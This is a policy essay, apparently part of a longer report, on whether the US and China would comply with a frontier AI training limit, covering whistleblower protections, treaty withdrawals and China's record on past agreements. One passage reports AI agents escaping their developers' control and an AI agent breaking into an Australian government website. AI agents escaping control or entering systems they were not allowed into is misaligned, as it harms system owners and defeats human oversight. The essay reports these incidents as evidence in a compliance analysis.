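An employee at an AI company could shorten those delays considerably. The main American law written for such employees is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it requires certain developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from retaliating against employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents.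 Those employees can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the employee gets monthly updates on the investigation, and directors and officers get quarterly summaries. Executives would therefore find it harder to claim later that they had not known about the concerns.

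SB 53 might not protect an engineer who only set up the computers for a secret training run. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes an older California law that covers employees in every industry but protects only reports of suspected legal violations. The engineer could report a crime if Congress had turned the AI limit into a statute. Otherwise, because of the Medellín problem, a secret run might break America's promise to China without breaking any law the engineer could point to.

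The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would apply nationwide. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal agencies or Congress about violations of federal law, security lapses or serious dangers to the public. Swenson noted in November 2026 that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.

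Neither measure would help much with classified work. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. Someone with a security clearance can take a complaint to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but risks prison by taking classified documents to a newspaper. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, to more than five years for sending a news website one report about Russian hacking. The law prosecutors used has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. An agency can also revoke an employee's clearance, and courts seldom second-guess the decision.

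The official route can still work quickly. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to an inspector general that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The administration at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but it became public within about six weeks and led the House to impeach Trump. It helped that the opposing party controlled the House and wanted to pursue the matter.

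Protecting whistleblowers would also help the United States show that it is keeping its word, because its promises would be more believable if thousands of engineers were free to contradict them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes whistleblower protection among four ways to check what AI developers say about their work.

### Could a really large programme stay secret?

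A frontier training run needs a data centre full of chips, so it would be harder to hide than eleven grams of toxin in a small vault. Size doesn't guarantee a leak, though people who doubt that the United States could cheat often assume it does. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, yet the public learned its purpose only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, three years after the army had taken charge.

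The government kept the Manhattan Project secret by telling most workers only what they needed for their own jobs. A few leaders in Congress knew its purpose and helped get its funding approved without debate. Newspaper editors went along with an official request not to mention atomic research. Even so, the army investigated more than 1,500 leaks of classified information. Harry Truman, who had asked about the project's spending as a senator, received a full briefing only after he became president.

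But two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The secrecy itself had been a clue as early as 1942. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that year that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin.

The Manhattan Project weakens the claim that democratic openness prevents secret programmes, but it doesn't show that a rival would fail to detect a secret American programme. For an AI limit, detection by China matters most, and Chinese intelligence may discover such a programme long before American voters do.

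The wartime conditions would also be hard to repeat. Most Americans supported the war, and editors had a patriotic reason to cooperate. An administration violating an AI limit in peacetime would be asking people to help it break a public promise, and some of them might think the work could kill everyone.

### How much depends on private companies

AI companies have so far been bad at keeping embarrassing information secret. According to the San Francisco complaint, after OpenAI's agents escaped in July, the press reported that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar incidents. The complaint's footnotes cite newspapers, broadcasters and a securities filing in which Anthropic told potential investors that an AI catastrophe might do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover. Much of this became public within weeks or a few months,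 while the biological secrets took four or five years to come out.

The comparison is a little unfair, since many of these incidents affected someone else's computers. The Australian government could complain when an AI agent got into one of its websites. A secret training run has no such victim, so its discovery would depend more on employees, suppliers and investors. Still, employees showed they are willing to speak when they signed the open letter on pacing, even though most of the signers presumably hoped to keep their jobs.

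Nearly all of this pressure depends on the work staying commercial. If the government moved frontier research into a classified laboratory, investors would receive no filings about it and California's business law would not apply. The researchers would need clearances, and anyone who sued would face the state secrets privilege. Leaving the work with a company under a classified contract might have much the same effect. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit originally brought only against Jeppesen Dataplan, a private company accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to countries where they were tortured, because litigating the case would have risked exposing state secrets.

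Automated AI research may weaken the constraint further, because a secret project would need fewer people, leaving fewer who might talk. The CIA's toxin stayed hidden largely because so few people knew about it. A future programme might need an enormous data centre but only a few dozen researchers, and the technicians who maintained the building might not know what the chips were being used for.

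The critics therefore have a strong case that an American company would struggle to cheat against its government's wishes, but their case is weaker if the government itself wants to cheat. A president would be most tempted to break an AI limit if advanced AI seemed vital to national security, which would also be the best excuse for classifying the work.

### The president can simply leave

There is an argument that the asymmetry runs the other way. A president who finds an AI limit inconvenient doesn't need a secret laboratory, because the United States can withdraw. American presidents have abandoned four well-known security agreements since 2001:

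| Agreement | What it did | How the United States left | Was China a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Limited missile defences | Six months' notice; out in June 2002 | No |
| Iran nuclear deal | Limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions | Presidential announcement in May 2018; sanctions back by November | Yes |
| INF Treaty | Banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Six months' notice; out in August 2019 | No |
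| Open Skies Treaty | Allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory | Six months' notice; out in November 2020 | No |

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty but has no rule for ending one. In 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to President Jimmy Carter's decision to terminate the defence treaty with Taiwan, without deciding who had the power to end it. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed a similar suit by 32 members of the House over withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Congress later required 120 days' warning before the government gave notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, but the Trump administration didn't wait. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. It could attach the same condition to an AI agreement, but no court has decided whether a president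 would have to obey it.

Some of these exits damaged America's reputation more than others. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, an accusation that NATO allies supported. Within three weeks of leaving, the United States tested a missile of the banned type, so both countries wanted to be free of the treaty. Trump's withdrawal from the Iran deal was the most damaging, because international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. The deal had no clause for an American exit, and the Obama administration had described it as a set of political commitments, not a treaty, so American officials could say that they had broken no binding promise. China, which had helped negotiate the deal, could answer that the UN Security Council had endorsed it and that Washington had broken its word.

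Chinese officials often bring up this record. In 2023 the foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which accused the United States of leaving treaties and organizations to serve its own interests, citing the INF and Open Skies exits among other examples. It also criticized American opposition to the proposed verification rules for biological weapons. China gives up nothing by making these complaints, and it was never bound by the INF or Open Skies treaties. But an American exit can affect China even when China isn't a party to the treaty. Shortly before the ABM withdrawal, Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, and two colleagues argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that American missile defences threatened the value of China's small nuclear force and that China would have to respond.

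On AI, Beijing's complaints have mostly concerned chips. In May 2025 the United States and China agreed on a tariff truce in Geneva. The next day the United States issued guidance warning that companies anywhere might break American rules by using certain Huawei AI chips. China's commerce ministry said in June that this and other measures had seriously undermined the agreement. Washington had already accused China of violating the truce, and it could reply that it was complying because the Geneva joint statement did not mention chips. An agreement to limit AI would invite the same dispute if it did not address chip controls.

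American AI policy has also changed abruptly after an election. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A Chinese leader who expects to stay in power for years has good reason to estimate how likely future presidents are to abandon an AI limit. If Chinese leaders put that chance at one in three for each new president, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would give the limit a 44% chance of surviving two changes of president.

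China would have six months' warning of an open American withdrawal. It could restart its own research in that time, but with far less compute than the United States. If the American advantage lasted through the agreement, a president could withdraw lawfully, restart research and openly pull ahead. Chinese leaders might find that as dangerous as American leaders would find a hidden Chinese data centre.

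## What would hold China to an AI limit, and how has it kept past agreements?

The critics' second premise, that nobody inside China would hold its government to an AI limit, is largely true of the national leadership, which no Chinese court or newspaper can overrule. But the leadership can hold companies and local officials to a limit, and can punish them faster and more harshly than an American president could. China's compliance would therefore depend heavily on whether its leaders wanted to comply, and earlier agreements give some evidence of when they do.

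### Courts, journalists and employees

China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to carry out its treaties, but says this must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. The leadership decides what counts as harm. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and in 2017 the country's chief justice told judges to resist the Western idea of an independent judiciary. Citizens can sue a government agency over a particular decision, such as a fine or a refused licence, and they sometimes win. But they cannot sue over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and that exclusion would probably cover an AI limit.

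Judges have more freedom when the defendant is a company. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, mentions a Chinese court that recently ruled that AI taking over a worker's job is not a legal reason to fire the worker. Journalists also have more room to criticize companies. In 2024 the Beijing News revealed that drivers were loading cooking oil into uncleaned tankers that had just carried industrial fuel, and the government opened an investigation.

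Criticism of national policy is much riskier. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that a proposed national internet ID would greatly expand state control, and the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Wang, a human rights researcher, adds that since 2012 the government has crushed independent organizations and imprisoned human rights lawyers. People in China who worry about AI can complain online, but hardly anyone is left to turn their complaints into pressure on the state.

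An engineer who revealed a secret training run to a foreign organization would be in real danger, because Chinese criminal law allows a life sentence for giving such organizations state secrets or intelligence. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for helping his American employer buy a commercial database of Chinese oil wells. In 2023 the government extended the counter-espionage law to any documents or data related to national security and interests, and in 2024 it required agencies to protect "work secrets" that fall short of state secrets. Both terms are vague, so the engineer couldn't be sure that even mentioning a data centre's electricity bill was safe. Americans also go to prison for leaking, but American secrecy law mostly affects people who have accepted a security clearance.

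Some Chinese secrets leak anyway. In February 2024, somebody posted hundreds of internal documents from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese security agencies. Nobody has publicly established who posted them.

The Chinese government encourages employees to report their employers. During a hunt for illegal makers of an ozone-destroying gas, ten chemical companies offered informants between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000), according to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which reproduces the government's account. An employee could similarly help Beijing catch a laboratory that broke an AI limit, but telling a foreign inspector that Beijing itself had broken the limit could count as espionage.

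### What Beijing can order companies to do

An American president might need a new law to make Google or OpenAI observe an AI limit, but Chinese leaders rarely have to wait for one. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, a financial company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. Ma had criticized financial regulators, and Wang calls Ma's long disappearance from public view the most famous warning to Chinese entrepreneurs. More recently, the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, then blocked the deal.

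China's ban on bitcoin mining may be the closest precedent for an AI limit, because mining also relies on warehouses full of specialized chips. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 46% of the world's mining capacity in April 2021. Beijing announced a crackdown in May, and the estimate fell to zero by July but was back at 22% in September. The estimates rely on where miners appear to connect from, and the Centre concluded that many had kept mining in secret, so China's share had probably never fallen to zero.

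Xiao Yi, the party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, protected miners for years. He gave a mining company subsidies and a reliable power supply, and had officials falsify statistics to hide that it used about a tenth of the city's electricity. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for abusing his power and taking bribes.

An AI laboratory would find it harder to hide from Beijing than Bitcoin miners did, because a frontier training run works best with its chips close together, while miners can scatter their machines across many small sites. This would help enforce a limit only while China's leaders want compliance. They could restart the work as abruptly as they had stopped it, and no Chinese company could go to court to refuse the order.

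### Rival agencies, local protectors and evasive laboratories

Even if China's leaders wanted to comply, they would have to make a large bureaucracy obey. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes at least eight Chinese bodies with a stake in AI, including the internet regulator, the economic planners, the security services and the military. None of them has both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and authority over the others. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but cannot direct the planners, the security services or the military. The military follows commercial AI through its own channels, so the diplomats who negotiated a limit might not know what the military was doing. Asia Society finds the American government badly fragmented too.

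The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in 2024. McGuire says the United States sent leading technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He takes this as a sign that Beijing was more interested in obtaining technology than in safety. Asia Society blames both governments for failing to build a lasting process, saying they relied on generalists who lacked technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

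Local governments are another obstacle, because officials win promotion partly by attracting investment and producing growth. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality sensors to lower the readings. Officials in other polluted areas under-reported emissions and delayed enforcement until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Officials in a city counting on an AI company for growth would have similar reasons to warn the company of an inspection.

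A laboratory might also cheat without any official's help. It could split a forbidden training run into pieces that each stayed under the cap, or use smuggled chips that appeared in no inventory. These tricks would work in any country, but a Chinese company would have fewer independent directors and reporters who might expose them.

If another government caught a Chinese laboratory breaking the limit, it would have to decide whether Beijing had cheated or lost control. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own agencies even when they disobey orders, but not automatically for private companies. A secret army project would therefore be a Chinese breach even if Xi knew nothing about it.

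The distinction also affects how a foreign government should respond. Passing on what it knows can help if Beijing has lost control of a company, but if Beijing ordered the work, doing so warns Beijing to hide the work better.

In 1996, the Clinton administration had to decide whether to impose sanctions after American intelligence found that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for enriching uranium. Chinese officials said that senior leaders had not known about the sale. The administration could not show that they had, and it decided against sanctions. In May, China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors.

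### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal trade secrets to benefit their own industries. The promise did not cover ordinary spying and included no inspections. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, recalls hopes that China would stop stealing corporate secrets, but is unsure whether those hopes included an end to the theft of American government personnel records.

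China made the promise under pressure. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions.

In June 2016 FireEye, an American security company, reported that breaches by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline had therefore started in 2014, well before the promise. FireEye thought Xi's reorganization of the military, the public exposure of Chinese hacking and the American response to it had all contributed.

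By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its word. That December prosecutors charged two hackers, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a campaign against companies in at least a dozen countries. According to the indictment, the group was active from 2006 to 2018, so it apparently never stopped. China's foreign ministry said that the United States had fabricated the facts and that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

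China may have more or less kept the promise for about two years, or it may have moved the work from careless military units to intelligence contractors who were better at hiding it. Anyone monitoring an AI limit could face the same uncertainty, because detected breaches may fall only because violators have become better at hiding them.

### Trade rulings

The World Trade Organization (WTO) provides a clearer record, because its panels publish their rulings and other members can see how China responds. China joined in December 2001. In a 2018 study for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu found that China had responded to nearly every completed case by opening its market at least a little. Timothy Webster, a legal scholar, was less impressed in 2014. He found that China generally changed the rules it had lost over, but called some of this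 "paper compliance".

A dispute over bank cards illustrates his complaint. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled that China had discriminated against foreign card networks, and China agreed to comply by July 2013. It then spent years writing licensing rules. No American network could process domestic payments in Chinese currency until American Express began doing so through a joint venture in 2020. By then, Chinese companies dominated the market. China moved faster after losing a case in August 2014 about rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It had abolished the disputed export quotas and duties by May 2015. In 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earths again, this time through a licensing system justified on security grounds.

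The US Trade Representative's office, which reports to Congress each year on China's compliance, argues that such rulings don't address the main problem. In its view, China changes the measure a panel condemned but pursues the same aim through subsidies and informal pressure on companies, which are harder to prove. China said in a 2018 white paper that it had fulfilled its commitments. It also complains that the United States has paralysed the WTO's appeals body by refusing to approve new judges.

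China may have obeyed most WTO rulings and still undermined their purpose by delaying. A country that loses a WTO case generally has to change its conduct only from then on and pays nothing for the years before the ruling, which makes delay attractive. If an AI agreement worked the same way, a laboratory could finish several forbidden training runs before anyone told it to stop.

### Missiles and nuclear tests

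The US State Department reports annually on whether other countries keep their arms control commitments, and has criticized China for decades. McGuire calls China's record poor. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. He also thinks Chinese leaders have had no experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe.

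The strongest evidence for his view concerns missile exports. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The State Department has repeatedly found Chinese companies still supplying missile programmes, including those of Iran and Pakistan. It regarded one trader, Li Fangwei, as a principal supplier to Iran's programme. In 2014, after American officials had complained to Beijing about him for years, it offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. China said it enforced its own export laws, and it objected to American sanctions on its citizens. Loss of control is not a convincing excuse, because a government that could close most of its bitcoin mines within weeks could probably have stopped one notorious trader.

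The accusation of secret nuclear tests is much less certain. China carried out its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which is not yet in force, but both say they have stopped nuclear explosions. In 2020 the State Department reported heavy activity at Lop Nur, China's test site, and questioned whether China was observing the American standard, which permits no explosive nuclear yield. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of muffling its tests to hide them from seismic stations.

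The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide monitoring network, said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. It later confirmed that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak to establish the cause. The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so a smaller test could escape notice. China denied the accusation and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own testing. The dispute remains unresolved because no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

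### The banned gas from eastern China

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every country has joined, banned production of CFC-11 from 2010. China announced that it had stopped making and importing such gases in July 2007, two and a half years early.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast after 2012 as in the decade before. By their estimate, emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 to 67,000, although countries were reporting almost no production. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might explain as much as half of the apparent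 increase. Air reaching Hawaii from eastern Asia had also begun to carry CFC-11 mixed with other industrial gases. The most likely explanation was unreported production.

Campaigners found some of the users within weeks. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a group based in Britain, investigated undercover and tested chemical samples bought online. In July 2018 it announced in *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using the gas. It put Chinese emissions at between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes a year. Feng explains in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* that the main legal substitute had become scarce and expensive, and that some foam makers said this had driven them back to CFC-11.

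The Chinese delegation responded angrily at a treaty meeting that month. Yang (2024), who was there, records in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* that the delegation condemned the campaigners' "baseless accusations" and how they had collected evidence. It also said that the authorities were following up on every company the group had named, and suggested that scientists could alert governments privately before publishing. By November China was admitting that its monitoring was extremely weak. Such an undercover investigation would probably be more dangerous now, under the 2023 counter-espionage law.

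Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues located the emissions more precisely in 2019. Since 2013, monitoring stations on Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, had recorded larger spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the researchers used weather data to work out where the gas had come from. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the team write that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, chiefly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase, and the source of the rest is still unknown. The team could not have traced the emissions using these stations if the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south.

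China disputed the finding, though it inspected extensively. A centre at the environment ministry said that inspectors had found no large-scale use of CFC-11 in foam and that significant consumption was "impossible", according to Hou (2019), in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*. Officials visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000). They visited another 656 the next summer. They also demolished three hidden factories, one behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province and two in Henan, where they found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11. The ministry had admitted at the outset that illegal producers were hard to uncover, Euronews (2018) reported.

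Seizures are far too small to explain thousands of tonnes of emissions a year. The authorities confiscated only 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018, according to China Daily. A single foam company in Zhejiang province bought 849.5 tonnes. Hou (2020) reported in *Nation sees 1st criminal verdict for pollution harmful to ozone* that a court sentenced the man who ran the company to ten months in prison. The court record in InforMEA, a database of environmental law, shows that he kept buying until June 2019, about eight months after the first national campaign ended. The New York Times (2021) concluded that Beijing had cracked down on the trade while denying that it was ever a serious problem.

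Emissions did fall. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, gives these estimates in a summary of two later studies:

| Period | World (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| Peak years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

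Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global decline, although the share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Measurements of related chemicals suggest that production there fell during 2017 and 2018, so some of the decline may have come before the scientists published their discovery in May 2018. Foam and other products in eastern China hold about 75,000 tonnes more of the gas than before 2013, and it will slowly leak out.

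Nothing suggests that China's leaders ordered any of this. Yang explains that regulators closely watched about 50 licensed chemical producers but had paid much less attention to the many small companies that made foam. The leaders had little to gain by protecting cheap insulation, and they risked losing aid. China had received more than any other country from the treaty's aid fund, and Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep contributing at the same level if illegal production continued.

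The case is good evidence that the Chinese government can make companies comply when outsiders expose a problem and the state gives up little by fixing it. But it is weak evidence about AI, because China's leaders treat AI as a strategic priority. In 2017 they set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

A second gas, HFC-23, suggests that low costs do not guarantee compliance. This powerful greenhouse gas is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. In 2021, China accepted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that requires factories to destroy it. Enforcing this should be easier than policing foam makers, since only about two dozen Chinese factories are involved and a properly run incinerator destroys 99.9% of the gas at little cost, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. But air samples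 from Jeju suggest that large Chinese emissions continued after 2021.

China accounted for between 18% and 55% of the worldwide gap between measured and reported HFC-23 emissions from 2015 to 2022, according to estimates by the treaty's scientists cited in IGSD (2024), an environmental policy group. Most of that period came before China took on the obligation. The Scientific Assessment Panel found that the gap persisted in 2023, at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, but did not give China's share for that year. China's embassy in Washington said the country had made "solid efforts of compliance", according to Inside Climate News' *Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant*.

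### When China has complied

| Commitment | Compliance | What compliance cost China | Foreign pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 ban | Companies broke it; Beijing acted after exposure | Little | Publicity, risk to aid |
| HFC-23 rules | Doubtful | Little | Mainly publicity |
| WTO rulings | Usually formal, sometimes late | Varied | Risk of authorized trade retaliation |
| Commercial hacking promise | Partial at best, then broken | A lot | Charges, threat of sanctions |
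| Missile export promise | Companies repeatedly broke it | Some trade and influence | Sanctions, mostly on companies |
| End to nuclear testing | No proven breach | Potentially a lot | Risk that others resume testing |

Foreign pressure explains more of this record than detection does. American officials knew about Li Fangwei for years, and prosecutors publicly named Chinese hackers without ending the hacking. But China made its promise on hacking when it expected sanctions, and it changed its trade rules when it faced retaliation that the WTO would have authorized. Its leaders' own interests probably matter most, because they have seldom given up something they valued unless refusing looked worse. HFC-23 fits this explanation less well, since compliance is cheap, though a problem that costs little to fix may also get little attention from top leaders.

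Nuclear testing is the best evidence that China can keep a commitment that requires sacrifice. China has conducted 45 announced tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China's weapons designers would probably learn more from new tests than American designers would. If the American accusation is wrong, China has refrained from testing for 30 years without a binding treaty or any inspection of its test site, possibly because it expected other countries to resume testing if it tested again. The critics can fairly reply that the table would not include a breach nobody detected.

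The domestic penalty for a breach, D in the earlier inequality, is close to zero for China's top leaders but can be enormous for their subordinates, as it was for Xiao Yi. A laboratory that defied Beijing would risk more than an American company that defied Washington. Nearly all the harm that could deter the leaders themselves would have to come from abroad or from the danger of the technology, and they would have to expect it to disappear if they complied. When American prosecutors brought their hacking charges in December 2018, the United States had already imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, partly over the theft of technology, so China had less to gain from keeping its promise.

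## Do open states keep agreements better than closed ones?

Determining whether a closed political system makes a country less likely to keep its word requires comparing several countries, not just examining China's record. Political scientists have made several such comparisons, usually by checking whether democracies keep military alliances, monetary rules and arms treaties better than dictatorships do, but their results conflict. They also measure democracy more often than openness, and the two are not quite the same. Singapore, for instance, has widely respected commercial courts, although one party has governed it since 1959.

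### Alliances and elections

In a 1996 study of military alliances in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the political scientist Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies outlasted both alliances between dictatorships and alliances that mixed the two. Many writers had assumed that democracies made unreliable partners because public opinion shifts and voters replace their leaders. An agreement between the United States and China would be a mixed one, so the result gives little reason to expect it to last. An alliance can also last for decades simply because nobody attacks its members, so its duration doesn't show that they would have kept their promises.

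Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that democracies were less likely to join a war when an ally needed them. Brett Ashley Leeds reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier, using wars from 1816 to 1944. In her data, dictatorships and major powers broke their alliance promises more often, probably because their leaders faced milder consequences. The finding about major powers is relevant to both the United States and China.

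Part of the disagreement may come from which countries become democracies. Gibler and Nieman found in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* that democracies were no more reliable than other allies once their model included the process by which states develop. Their later research summary, *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023), attributed reliability to a country's strategic position and its opportunities to back out, not to its domestic institutions.

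Changes of leader seem to threaten agreements less in democracies than in dictatorships. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) found that between 1919 and 1989, dictatorships were more likely to abandon an alliance early after a new leader took power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. Such changes had no similar effect in democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, explain that democratic rules for choosing leaders and making policy leave a new leader less room, and less reason, to change course. On this evidence, a succession in Beijing could threaten an AI limit more than an American election would, although it would happen less often. But these findings are averages over many democracies, and the American withdrawals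 from agreements since 2001 fit them badly.

The laws of war bear more directly on the fear that America would stay bound while China cheated. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side violated the rules, the other almost always did too. Domestic institutions made democracies somewhat slower to abandon a treaty that the enemy had already broken, but Morrow still concluded that one-sided restraint was rare. If peacetime governments behave similarly, the United States wouldn't observe an AI limit for long after discovering a serious Chinese breach, so the scenario critics fear depends on the breach staying hidden.

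### Courts, currencies and nuclear weapons

Dodge and Hochberg base their argument on the rule of law rather than elections. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000), a well-known study, separates the two. It examines a permanent promise that members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can choose to make under Article VIII of its founding agreement, to let people exchange money freely to pay for imports, interest and other current bills. This promise can become hard to keep when foreign currency runs short.

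Simmons studied how countries that had accepted the article behaved from 1982 to 1995. Her models used 607 to 691 annual observations. She measured the rule of law on a six-point scale that a political-risk firm published for investors. Raising a country's score from 2.3 to 5.7, with everything else equal, cut the predicted probability of a violation by 45 percentage points. Democracy made little or no difference once she accounted for other factors. Her earlier research had linked democracy with worse compliance among countries that had joined the IMF by 1980.

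This supports Dodge and Hochberg's choice of the rule of law, but Simmons's explanation for the result doesn't carry over well to AI. The IMF rarely punished violators. Simmons argues that investors punished them by avoiding countries whose promises they no longer trusted, and that a country with good courts had a valuable reputation to lose. Investors would not punish a secret training run in this way, and might welcome what it produced. Violations of Article VIII are also fairly public, because the IMF publishes data on each country's restrictions, so the study cannot show whether the rule of law prevents secret violations.

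She also found that governments were much more likely to violate the article when others in their region were doing so. Governments with more capable bureaucracies were also more likely to violate it, presumably because currency controls take skill to run. The United States and Canada had perfect records up to 1997, but so did Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

Research on nuclear weapons suggests that the category of closed states is too broad. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek the bomb. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that these studies had grouped together very different dictatorships. They singled out personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates the state. For most of the period studied, they identified these regimes with an index of eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls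 the security forces and whether the politburo merely approves the leader's decisions. Stalin and Mao count as personalist rulers on this index, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not.

In a 2012 draft, Way and Weeks compared how often personalist and other regimes pursued nuclear weapons from 1946 to 2009. Using one set of dates for the programmes, personalist regimes did so in 5.4% of their years in power, compared with 2.7% for all other regimes. Using another set, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. The gap remained after they allowed for differences such as the number of neighbouring countries and military resources. Way and Weeks explain that a personal ruler may want the bomb to protect the regime from foreign intervention, and has few colleagues able to object to the cost.

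China has moved towards personal rule since 2012. Xi had presidential term limits removed in 2018 and filled the party's top committee with allies in 2022. If the pattern holds for AI, a more collective Chinese leadership might be a safer partner than the present one, even if China remained just as closed.

A country can seek nuclear weapons without breaking an agreement, however, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The closest thing to a test of compliance is research by Steven Miller and Scott Sagan, mentioned by Way and Weeks, which found that democracies that join the treaty stick to it more durably. The members best known for running secret weapons programmes, including Iraq and Libya, were dictatorships. Democracies have cleaner records, though South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000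 without telling international inspectors. The nuclear record is probably the best cross-national evidence the critics have.

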